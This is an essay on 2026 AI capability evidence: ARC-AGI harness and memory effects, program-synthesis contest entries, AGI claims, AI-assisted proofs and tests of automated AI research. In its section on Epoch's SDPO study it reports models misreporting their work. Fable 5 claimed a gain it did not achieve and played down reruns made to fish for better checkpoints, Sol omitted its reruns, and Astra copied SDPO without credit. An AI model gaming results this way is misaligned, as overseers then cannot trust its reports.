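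On the blocks puzzle, models with both reasoning training and the interpreter succeeded every time. Those with only the interpreter achieved little, and those with only reasoning training achieved nothing. On the checkers puzzle, neither the training nor the interpreter helped. The same tool can therefore be sufficient, useful only to a better model, or useless, depending on the puzzle.

The interpreter could also make results worse. With only three blocks, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in four of five attempts when it wrote out the moves, but in only one of five when it had to write a program. Notes sometimes worked in place of code. With a scratchpad it could keep for up to five rounds of writing, DeepSeek-R1 solved the nine-block puzzle in four of five attempts, but it still failed with nine disks.

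Song and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-R1 with Python solved the river puzzle four times out of five at every size they tried, from 3 to 13 pairs. They say they kept Apple's boat sizes. If so, the puzzles with seven or more pairs have no solution, and either the set-up or the marking must have been wrong. It is safer to leave their river results out.

The experiment used only five attempts per puzzle and models from 2024 and 2025, so it provides little evidence about what current systems can do. But it does undermine a broad reading of Apple's result, because the models collapsed on the Tower of Hanoi when they had to write out every move, but not when they could write a program and have Python run it.

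### Two memory settings

In July 2026 OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, changing only the model's memory. The model had done badly under ARC Prize's Standard harness, which discarded its hidden reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, which summarises a long history.

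The score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. It spent less time thinking before each move because it no longer had to work out the game again.

The settings nearly tripled the score on the public games. Comparing 38.3 percent with Sol's verified 7.8 percent makes the gain look almost fivefold, but the 7.8 percent is for the secret games. OpenAI reported only the joint effect of the two settings, so it is unclear from these figures which one mattered more.

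OpenAI argued that its settings were the fair ones because it trains and sells its models with them. Chollet largely accepted this. He says in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but that he can accept it if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now reports results from both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter.

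Neither setting is a tool, because neither gives the model a new way to calculate or look things up. The Provider Adapter is not a tool either, for the same reason, so Astra's near-perfect score is evidence that the harness matters but not that a model needs to run code.

### Astra at six levels of effort

ARC Prize tested Astra in both harnesses at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts. These are its scores on the secret games:

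| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Points added by the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

Raising the reasoning effort from none to maximum adds 27.5 points in the Standard harness but only 1.9 in the Provider Adapter. TNW stressed that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness, and concluded that the scaffolding mattered more than the reasoning setting.

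That is true of the range tested, but it doesn't show that a model with a good memory hardly needs to reason. With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra was only 3.3 points short of 100, so more reasoning could not add much. It is fairer to compare the share of the shortfall that each change removes. Maximum effort removes 42 percent of it in the Standard harness (27.5 of 64.8 points) and 58 percent with the adapter (1.9 of 3.3). The adapter removes about 95 percent of it whether Astra reasons or not. Measured this way, there is little sign that either the adapter or reasoning makes the other less useful. The games are too easy for Astra with its memory intact to show what reasoning adds, and a difference of 1.9 points between single runs could be chance.

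In the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5 percent at the low reasoning setting and twice that with no reasoning. A small amount of reasoning may do more harm than good when the harness discards it after each move. Scores in this harness may also vary a lot from run to run, in which case the exact gaps in the table deserve little weight.

The better memory also saved money. At maximum effort, the Standard run cost $26,098 and the adapter run cost $17,332. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort, it used 49 percent fewer tokens with the adapter. Poetiq's 2025 refinement loop had raised scores, but at a much higher cost.

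### PRO-LONG: a complete log and a code interpreter

Measuring what code adds requires a harness that lets the model write and run it. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started from an ordinary coding agent, which can write files and run programs, and added a log. After every move, the harness appends the model's short plan, the action and the resulting board to a text file, and it never summarises or deletes anything. The file can exceed 320,000 lines. The model searches it with code instead of reading it all, for example to find every move that changed the score.

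The researchers then took tools away from GPT-5.5. Each score is an average over the 25 public games, with at most 500 moves per game:

| What GPT-5.5 had | Score |
|---|---|
| The log, and a tool for reading files | 23.1% |
| The same, plus text search | 27.2% |
| The same, plus Python | 38.3% |
| The same, plus tools for writing and editing files | 41.2% |
| All the tools but no log | 24.0% |

Python made the largest difference among the tools, 11 points. The log added about 17 points to the score of a model with all the tools. GPT-5.5 scored about 24 percent with only the log, and about the same with only the tools. There is no run with neither. The nearest result is GPT-5.5's 0.43 percent in the Standard harness, but ARC Prize measured that on the secret games, not the public ones. If a run with neither would also have scored close to zero on the public games, the log and the tools together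 add slightly less than the sum of their separate effects.

Fox and colleagues also tested the effect of the model's own notes. After each call to the model, they deleted every file it had written. This lowered the score from 24.0 to 19.9 percent without the log, but only from 41.2 to 40.7 percent with it. Notes matter most when a model has no other record, as in the Standard harness.

The log and code helped most in games that need a long memory or a long plan. In m0r0, the player moves two blocks through a maze. GPT-5.5 wrote a small simulator of the game without being told to, and used it to search for routes of more than 50 moves. It scored 100 percent in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2 percent without it. In games where the current board reveals most of the rules, both versions did well.

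Fox and colleagues also kept the harness fixed and changed the model. The log raised the scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 by between 15.7 and 21.0 points, a similar gain for all three. Their scores still differed greatly. With the log and the 500-move limit, Fable 5 scored 82.1 percent, counting the better of two runs for each game. GPT-5.5 scored 60.1 percent even when counting the best of five.

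NetHack, a long dungeon game in which death ends the attempt, provides a test outside ARC. The score estimates the chance that a human player who had got that far would go on to win. Over five successive attempts, with the log carried from one to the next, GPT-5.6's best score averaged 24.5 percent, compared with 13.5 percent without the log. For Kimi, an open-weight Chinese model, the figures were 11.3 and 5.1 percent. The log added more points for GPT-5.6, the stronger model, but roughly doubled both models' scores. GPT-5.6's best single attempt with PRO-LONG scored 25.7 percent, while the best by the newer Astra, without tools, scored 20.6 percent. GPT-5.6 had ten such attempts and Astra had five, so GPT-5.6's lead may be partly due to luck.

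ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG and described what it built, but didn't give a score. Astra wrote its own tools for each game, including programs to read the board, model the rules and search for plans. In tu93, a maze with guards, it started with a pathfinding program, maze_solver.py. It then added programs to handle combat, predict how patrols would move, and compare its predictions with what happened. Nobody had supplied operations for these games, whereas Wind had supplied them for the grid puzzles in 2020. But ARC Prize noted that its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so a result in PRO-LONG reflects the model and its tools together.

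### How much of the score came from the harness

TNW headlined its story "OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model". The harness did matter, since Astra would not have scored 99.9 percent in the Standard harness. But it does not follow that the model didn't matter, because weaker models scored far lower than Astra in that same harness. Even Claude Opus 5, which ARC Prize tested only at high effort, scored almost 25 points below Astra at that setting.

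The rise from Sol's 7.8 percent to Astra's 98.6, both at maximum effort, can be split between the model and the harness, but the split depends on which is changed first. Changing the model first adds 54.9 points, and then adding the adapter adds 35.9. Calculating the split in the other order requires Sol's score on the secret games with its memory preserved, which nobody has published. If the memory settings added 25 points there, as they did on the public games, the harness would account for 25 points and the model for about 66. The model gets the larger share either way, and its share would be larger still if Sol gained less on the secret games.

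The adapter also contains no rules, hints or strategies for the games, only what the model itself has produced, so it does not correct the model's mistakes about how a game works.

The best evidence for the headline comes from harnesses that do more. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness called Schema, which has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against past moves and plan with it. Sol scored 95.35 percent with Schema on the public games, up from 13.3 percent in the official harness. The Schema score is somewhat inflated, because the team reran every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. *Nvidia just showed that the harness, not the AI model* (2026), SnipVote's summary of a TechCrunch article, reports that Opus 5's score rose from 30 to 100 percent in a harness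 built by Nvidia, but does not specify which games it played.

So a good harness can nearly make up for the difference between Sol and Astra on these games, but it did not do the same for GPT-5.5. The best specialised harness in Fox and colleagues' comparison, which had about 600 lines of instructions, brought GPT-5.5 to 45.1 percent under the 500-move limit. Astra scored higher on the secret games with only its notes. The move limit held GPT-5.5 back somewhat, but the pattern resembles that on the block puzzles, where the interpreter helped the reasoning models far more than the ordinary ones.

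Which score counts as the model's own depends on what one considers part of the system. The Standard harness treats every company's model alike, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in it. But people remember their reasoning from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter, which lets the model do the same, is arguably closer to the human testers' conditions than the Standard harness, which discards the reasoning, or PRO-LONG, which adds a computer. The Provider Adapter score seems more relevant for judging what a complete system can learn.

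The 54.9-point difference between Sol and Astra reflects everything that changed between the two models, so the model's large share is weaker support for scaling than it looks. To isolate the effect of scale, OpenAI would have to run models that differ only in training compute through the same harness.

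## 2026: program-writing agents in the ARC Prize, and whether the two views have merged

Outsiders can see more of how a system gets its score in the ARC Prize contest than in tests of commercial models, because entries still have to run offline and prizewinners have to publish their code.

In 2025 the winning entry scored 24.03 percent on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. On 4 December 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation announced that Yi-Chia Chen had won with 91.25 percent. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85 percent, the score earlier contests had required for the grand prize. According to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026), Chen was the first to win the ARC-AGI Grand Prize. The foundation had promised the prize to the best team of 2026 whatever its score, because this was the last contest on ARC-AGI-2.

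Tufa Labs, which came second on those puzzles, won the contest on the ARC-AGI-3 games with 72.56 percent. Leading commercial models score close to that in the Standard harness, where Faisal reports 70.3 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 81.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. The comparison is loose, because the secret games were different and contest entries may run code, which the Standard harness doesn't allow. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 is still unclaimed.

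Faster hardware doesn't explain the rise on ARC-AGI-2, since entrants in 2025 also had 12 hours on four graphics chips. Competition may have been stiffer, with 8,466 teams in 2026 compared with 1,455 in 2025, although the 2026 teams were spread over two contests instead of one. Entrants in 2026 also had much better open-weight models to build on. The winning entry in 2025, built by NVIDIA researchers, adapted a model with 4 billion parameters, according to the company. Some of the newer models may also have been trained on more ARC-style puzzles, as ARC Prize suspected of Gemini 3.

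### One system, step by step

Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system for both contests. It runs Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, inside Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. On the grid puzzles it works like this:

1. Several agents work on the same puzzle independently, each in its own workspace.
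2. Each agent writes a program that turns input grids into output grids, and tests it.
3. A refiner inspects the agents' solutions and revises the candidate answers.

Because the agents work separately, one agent's early mistake doesn't mislead the others. The refiner can be useful even when every test passes, since two programs may reproduce the examples but produce different final grids.

In the games, the agent has no examples to start from and has to produce its own evidence:

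1. It forms a hypothesis about the rules and tries a short batch of actions to test it.
2. It writes the rules it has confirmed, the hypotheses it has ruled out and any reusable scripts to files.
3. When its history outgrows the model's input, it carries on from the files.

A record of rejected ideas addresses a weakness that ARC Prize saw in the spring, when GPT-5.5 identified a game's mirror effect and then again raised the possibility that the game was Tetris. Frieder's system doesn't train any weights on the test games and has no separate network trained to explore. It stores everything it learns about a game in text and files.

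Much of the work went into fitting the model into memory. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, its 176 billion parameters take up 352 gigabytes, but the four L4 chips used for ARC-AGI-2 have only 96 gigabytes in total. The model consists largely of "experts", parts of the network that are active for only some tokens. Frieder removed some of the experts and stored the rest at three bits per parameter. At three bits, even the full model would need only about 66 gigabytes. Frieder then trained the compressed model to imitate the original. A small model also drafts text for the large one to check, which is faster than generating every token with the large model.

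The best submissions scored 87.22 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in 12 hours, and 75.56 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in nine hours on a single larger chip. Both scores come from the public leaderboard. Entrants can see that leaderboard while they tune their systems, so the scores don't show how the system would rank against Chen's or Tufa Labs' private results.

Frieder concludes that no single technique is enough, and that top results come from many complementary choices in how the model is designed, trained and run. That may well be true, but some choices can matter far more than others. A refiner can't help unless the model can write a nearly correct program, and cleverly compressing a weak model would not have helped much.

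### Systems with little or no language model

Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* tests how far a system can get without a large language model. Its program finder, AlexNot, has no neural network. It keeps a population of candidate programs, alters them, and favours those that best compress the puzzle, meaning short programs that leave few errors to correct. A blind search would have far too many programs to try, so pattern-matchers based on core knowledge, such as objects and counting, guide the search.

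AlexNot scored 13.33 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time and about $0.000035 per puzzle. The 2025 winner, NVARC, cost $0.20 per puzzle, over 5,000 times as much. Wind's brute-force program from 2020 scored 1.6 percent on the semi-private set. AlexNot's lead over Wind's program may be smaller than it looks, because AlexNot's authors could study the public puzzles, and Wind's program did better on public puzzles than on private ones.

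Case and Danger then combined AlexNot with NVARC and scored 31.53 percent on the contest leaderboard, about 7.5 points above NVARC's winning score. The two scores may come from different halves of the test, so the gain is approximate. AlexNot added little running time, since it goes through all 240 puzzles in less than five minutes of the 12 hours allowed. A related program rediscovered known equations in physics, the life sciences and business from sparse, noisy data, which suggests that the method isn't limited to coloured grids.

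Small neural networks have improved too. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. It learned from the training puzzles and the example pairs of the test puzzles, with the test answers hidden. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, reached 35.69 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

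| System | Method | ARC-AGI-2 score | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vakde's transformer | Small network trained from scratch | 7% | Not stated |
| AlexNot | Symbolic search, no network | 13.33% | Public evaluation set |
| AlexNot with NVARC | Symbolic search and a 4-billion-parameter model | 31.53% | Contest leaderboard |
| 76-million-parameter network | Trained from scratch | 35.69% | Public leaderboard |
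| Frieder's agents | 176-billion-parameter model that writes programs | 87.22% | Public leaderboard |

Frieder's model has about 2,300 times as many parameters as the 76-million-parameter network, and the system using it scored 51.5 points higher on the same leaderboard. The systems differ in much besides size, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of scale. But neither search nor training on the puzzles alone has yet replaced what a large pretrained model contributes to solving them.

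The small systems look better by Chollet's measure than by their scores, because they had so little experience to draw on. AlexNot was not trained on outside data, although Case and Danger supplied a good deal of knowledge through the pattern-matchers. They also used Anthropic's Claude models to help with the code and research. They regard AlexNot as a proof of concept for giving symbolic reasoning a larger role, but they don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

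### Marcus's claim and the scaling reply

Gary Marcus considers the success of models that run code a victory for neurosymbolic AI. He argued this in 2025 in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* and again in April 2026 in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, an essay about Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. In the agent's leaked source code, Marcus found a central file of 3,167 lines, which he describes as largely a big if-then conditional with 486 branch points. He considers this classical symbolic AI, counts code interpreters as symbolic AI too, and writes that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling". In May, Marcus (2026) called the laboratories' use of harnesses and symbolic tools "absolute vindication".

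He is right that exact tools can add a lot. Python raised GPT-5.5's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by 11 points, and the Tower of Hanoi results depended entirely on having an interpreter. His statement about scaling has much weaker support. A count of branch points shows that a harness contains rules, as most software does, but it doesn't measure how much those rules improve the results. Measuring that would require varying the model and the harness separately.

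*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that, in Nvidia's harness, GPT-5.5 scored 50.2 percent on the public games of ARC-AGI-3 and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1 percent. Without the harness, Sol scored 13.3 percent. The harness therefore added about 72 points to Sol's score, and replacing GPT-5.5 with Sol in the harness added about 35. Together, these results count against both the view that only the symbolic part matters and the view that only the model does.

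Some readers object that Marcus defines neurosymbolic AI so broadly that he can't be proved wrong. In a forum thread on his 2025 essay, *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, a commenter called ACCount36 wrote that if a Python interpreter counts, the big AI companies have been "winning" since 2022, and called the essay a surrender. The charge of surrender is unfair, since Marcus argued for combining the two approaches in a 2001 book. But the breadth of his definition is a real problem, because if every model that calls a program is neurosymbolic, the success of such models can't show how much symbolic machinery developers should build.

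Believers in scale can also reply that the model learned to write programs through general training. Qwen learned Python, a language people already used, from examples and practice, as it learned French. Nobody gave it a special language for coloured grids or a procedure for searching through programs in one. On this view, the interpreter is only a tool, and the intelligence is in knowing what to use it for.

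The reply is strong against the view that developers would have to write the operations by hand, as Wind did. It is a weaker defence of larger pretraining runs, because modern models also learn to program through reinforcement learning, where an exact check helps to produce the skill. Some of Frieder's submissions used weights from further reinforcement learning, so not all of their ability came from general training.

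### Who supplies the language, the search and the check

Program synthesis needs a language to write programs in, a way to search for a good program, and a way to test whether a program works. Calling a system "neurosymbolic" or "scaled" does not specify where each of these came from.

| System | Language | Search | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind's program (2020) | 142 operations that Wind wrote | A fixed procedure that Wind wrote | The puzzle's examples |
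| AlexNot (2026) | Chosen by its authors | Evolution, with the authors' pattern-matchers | How well a program compresses the examples |
| Greenblatt's system (2024) | Python | GPT-4o's guesses, within Greenblatt's plan of sampling and revision | The examples, run by the harness |
| Frieder's system (2026) | General-purpose code | The agents' decisions, within Frieder's arrangement | Tests that the agents run, and the games' responses |
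| GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG (2026) | Python and Astra's own notation | Search programs that Astra writes | Astra's predictions, compared with what happened |

Between 2020 and 2026, the most successful systems shifted the language and much of the search from the developer to the model. If this continues, hand-built search should help less as models improve, as the scaling view predicts. If Chollet is right that deep recombination needs a dedicated search procedure, hand-built search should keep helping, and should help more on problems whose solutions have many dependent steps.

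The entries on ARC-AGI-3 offer some evidence that the hand-built parts around the model are shrinking. In June, Tufa Labs won an interim prize with The Duck, in which a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model plays by writing and running Python. ARC Prize reports that hand-crafted tools made this model perform worse, and that the team credited its gains to image input and better base models. The third-placed entry could generate several candidate actions and have an arbiter choose among them, but this feature was switched off in its best run.

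Nvidia's harness also became simpler. An earlier version used six specialised agents with 1,821 lines of instructions, plus a 4,690-line engine for testing theories against past moves. One agent with a 50-line guide replaced them. These line counts overstate the simplification, because general features of Nvidia's agent software, such as its memory and live Python session, took over some of the engine's work. PRO-LONG, by Fox and colleagues, won first place in the contest's paper track with an agent that has about 30 lines of instructions. With Claude Opus 4.6, the agent scored 42.4 percent on the public games, compared with 39.0 percent for Arcgentica, a harness in which one agent directs four specialists.

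None of this shows that search has become unimportant. *PRO-LONG*'s agents still write search programs, and GPT-5.5 did slightly better in a more elaborate harness. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that can build useful programs that model a game's rules, but is unreliable at exploring, comparing alternatives and using those programs. Chollet would want a better search for these tasks.

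High scores on the public games are also poor evidence of how much an agent worked out for itself, because its developers could study those games while designing its tools. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several agents that build and test models of each game and score between 99 and 100 percent, at a cost of $400 to about $3,000. *Executable World Models* says that only private games can settle whether its own tools are general, and the developer of the third-placed June entry found that results on the public games did not reliably predict scores on the competition leaderboard.

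Astra's near-perfect score without an interpreter counts against the claim that a system must run explicit programs, at least for games of this size. The score is compatible with the claim that a system must construct programs in some form, since Astra may have done so in its notes, but that claim is much harder to test.

The way programs are checked has changed least. Agents now write their own tests, but they still rely on feedback from the puzzles and games, and many real problems don't provide such feedback.

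The two views have largely merged in engineering, since the leading contest systems use large trained models to write and test programs. They still differ as explanations, because someone who expects scale to be enough can treat program search as one more skill that training will supply, while Chollet still expects it to need its own methods.

### What Ndea is attempting

After leaving Google, Chollet founded Ndea with Mike Knoop to develop such methods, as The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI* reports. In its launch letter, Ndea said that every leading laboratory was beginning to explore program synthesis, but that most thought it a small component of AGI, whereas Ndea considers it as important as deep learning. Ndea compared program synthesis in 2025 to deep learning around 2012, when deep learning was just beginning its rapid growth. Its longer-term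 aim is AI capable of "independent invention and discovery".

The company's approach goes further than giving a language model an interpreter. Envisioning's glossary entry *symbolic descent* describes a method from Chollet's laboratory that would replace the model's enormous set of fitted numbers with the shortest program that explains the data. Such a system should need less data and generalise better, but it would lose the main advantage of neural networks, which is that training can improve them by changing their numbers slightly in whichever direction reduces the error. Programs can't be improved this way because changing one symbol may do nothing or may break the program completely, so the method needs new ways to search.

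*Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane et al., 2026), co-written by Ndea researcher Clément Bonnet, describes one approach to that problem. Hand-made languages take a lot of work to create and may not transfer to new subjects, so the paper's system, NLI, learns its own. One part of NLI generates an initial program from the examples, and a neural network runs it. Because the network is built from adjustable numbers throughout, the system can calculate how to change the program so that its output comes closer to the examples, and repeat this until the program fits.

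NLI learns its language, whereas Wind's program uses one designed by a person and a coding agent uses one from existing software. Macfarlane and colleagues report that NLI did better than in-context learning, test-time training and an earlier program-learning network on tasks that require new combinations of familiar parts. All three are neural methods, so the comparison does not show whether a learned language can compete with a large model that writes Python.

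## Autumn 2026: claims that AGI has arrived, and tests of research and invention

Ndea was still looking for new methods when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that existing ones had already produced AGI. He closed the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he thought people might eventually see Astra as the model that brought AGI. If he is right, that strongly supports the scaling view, since Astra came out of OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 graphics chips.

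Brockman was giving a personal opinion. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said "I think we're there" but left readers to decide for themselves. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied, in the account that Siegler quotes, that the term no longer had contractual consequences, as it once did in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

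Information Age reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which is a major partner of OpenAI, wrote that "AGI has arrived". ARC Prize, whose benchmark Brockman had cited, called Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but did not claim it was AGI.

### The two definitions applied to Astra

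Brockman based his case largely on Astra's ability to use a computer as a person does, an idea he has had since 2015, according to Fortune (2026). A model that can operate any program through the screen doesn't need an engineer to connect it to each one. OpenAI said Astra could lay out a circuit board and fill in a draft tax return, among other things. This matters for the economic definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, because so much paid work is done on computers. But a demonstration of many tasks doesn't show that a model does them better than the people who do them for a living. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* noted that one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work was missing from the launch.

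Epoch AI has tested models on the work of its own staff. In an early attempt, its researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over parts of his job, and the AI failed every task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, used a wider set of regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they expect of human work. Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did best, each with an average score of 65 percent. In November Epoch tested six models, including the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. None met its standard for an employee, Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

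One research group's tasks are a small sample of the work done in the economy, and models may do better at more routine jobs. But the claim that Astra meets the charter's definition needs evidence from many occupations, and the evidence from this occupation is against it.

Astra comes closer to meeting the ARC Prize definition, which is the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In the Provider Adapter it learned nearly all of the unfamiliar games, usually in fewer moves than people. This evidence is strong but narrow, because the games test only some of the skills a human can learn. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the games measure "a very specific part of AGI". He was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

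### The mathematics of 2026

Outside of puzzles, the strongest evidence comes from mathematics. An open problem is a good test of Chollet's view that language models retrieve stored programs, because the training text doesn't contain the solution, though it may contain many of the techniques.

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The corners of a square with sides one unit long give four such pairs. Erdős conjectured that, even in the best arrangement, the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the conjecture, and that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

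By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, as OpenAI mentions in its post on the ARC-AGI-3 memory settings. The conjecture is that in any network of points and lines where no single line is the only link between two parts, one can choose a set of loops that together run along every line exactly twice.

The same model did badly on ARC-AGI-3. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called its score "scandalous" for such a capable system, and better memory settings made up only part of the shortfall. A model that could settle an open conjecture was evidently still bad at learning a small video game. This was a problem for anyone who expected ability to broaden evenly with scale, at least until Astra came out in September.

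The most famous result came in November. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and extends it to complex numbers s, which have a real and an imaginary part. The hypothesis is that wherever the function equals zero and the real part of s lies between 0 and 1, the real part is exactly 1/2. This limits how far the number of primes can stray from the standard estimate. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, for example, and the hypothesis guarantees that the estimate is off by no more than about 1.1 million.

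In August, an unreleased research version of Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but found a new result on a related problem in the attempt. The paper on the result names Claude as its author and credits Jarred Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians, Ralph Furman and Levent Alpöge, then examined the result. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the hypothesis as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

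Three months later, on 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. By his account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began with a simpler kind of mathematics, then steered the work towards another kind in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

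He published the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It runs to 17 million lines, likely more than all the Lean code ever written by people, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several proof checkers the next day. No readable version exists. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt to produce one passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

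These proofs are hard to explain as retrieval, but it is less clear how much they depended on tools. A proof in Lean is itself a program, and the checker gives the exact feedback that program synthesis needs. Nobody could have trusted an argument of that length without Lean, but the checker may have helped more with confirming the main ideas than with finding them.

It is also hard to tell how much Alpöge's guidance added. Claude failed in August, when Sumner was guiding it, and succeeded when Alpöge, a professional mathematician, chose the direction, but the model may have improved in between.

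### Research without a proof checker

Companies also want AI to do AI research, where a computer can't simply confirm that an idea is right. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which a model has to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The published method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch chose two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. It gave each 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time and a strong existing method to beat, and blocked their internet access.

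On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower, and some of the gain came from repeating runs. At similar running times and without the repeats, it achieved 15 percent, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, contrary to the model's claim.

Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which can improve the best result by chance. If luck typically moves a score by a point in either direction, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method is useless. The transcripts show that both models recognised the problem. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out.

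By the time Epoch finished, newer models were available that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO without crediting it. Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO, but abandoned the attempt after several bad experiments. Neither model matched the original, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the paper.

Models that already knew the idea also fell short, so part of the problem was carrying it out. This complicates the obvious reading of the study, that AI can't invent. SDPO is also only one method, and it is a demanding comparison because its inventors published it after it had worked, while most new training ideas don't work.

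*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent a more open task. The team took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. The agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for Anthropic's models and further credit for chips to answer each question. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question. By contrast, the team considers ordinary peer review overstretched and erratic.

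The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. They may have favoured their own approach, and two projects are too few to support a general rule. But the finding fits the distinction the team draws in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (AI as Normal Technology) between narrow tasks with easily verifiable results, where agents have made progress, and research as a whole.

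### Faster research without independent research

AI can speed up research a good deal without being able to do it alone. In July GPT-5.6 Sol took a brief prompt, chose the settings and chips, and ran the later stages of training for a smaller model called Luna, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. If coding and running experiments take 60 percent of a project's time and AI makes that part ten times faster, the project takes 46 percent of the original time, with people still doing the rest of the work.

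The best evidence of such a speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. With access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It judged that most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

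The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, so it can be correct even if agents remain poor at open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

Some enthusiasts concede part of the sceptics' case. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes the newsletter Import AI, is very confident that AI will keep improving at engineering, but accepts that there is little evidence of "big paradigm-shifting insights". Even if research hardly improves, he expects companies to move faster and get more out of each worker.

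### The invention gap

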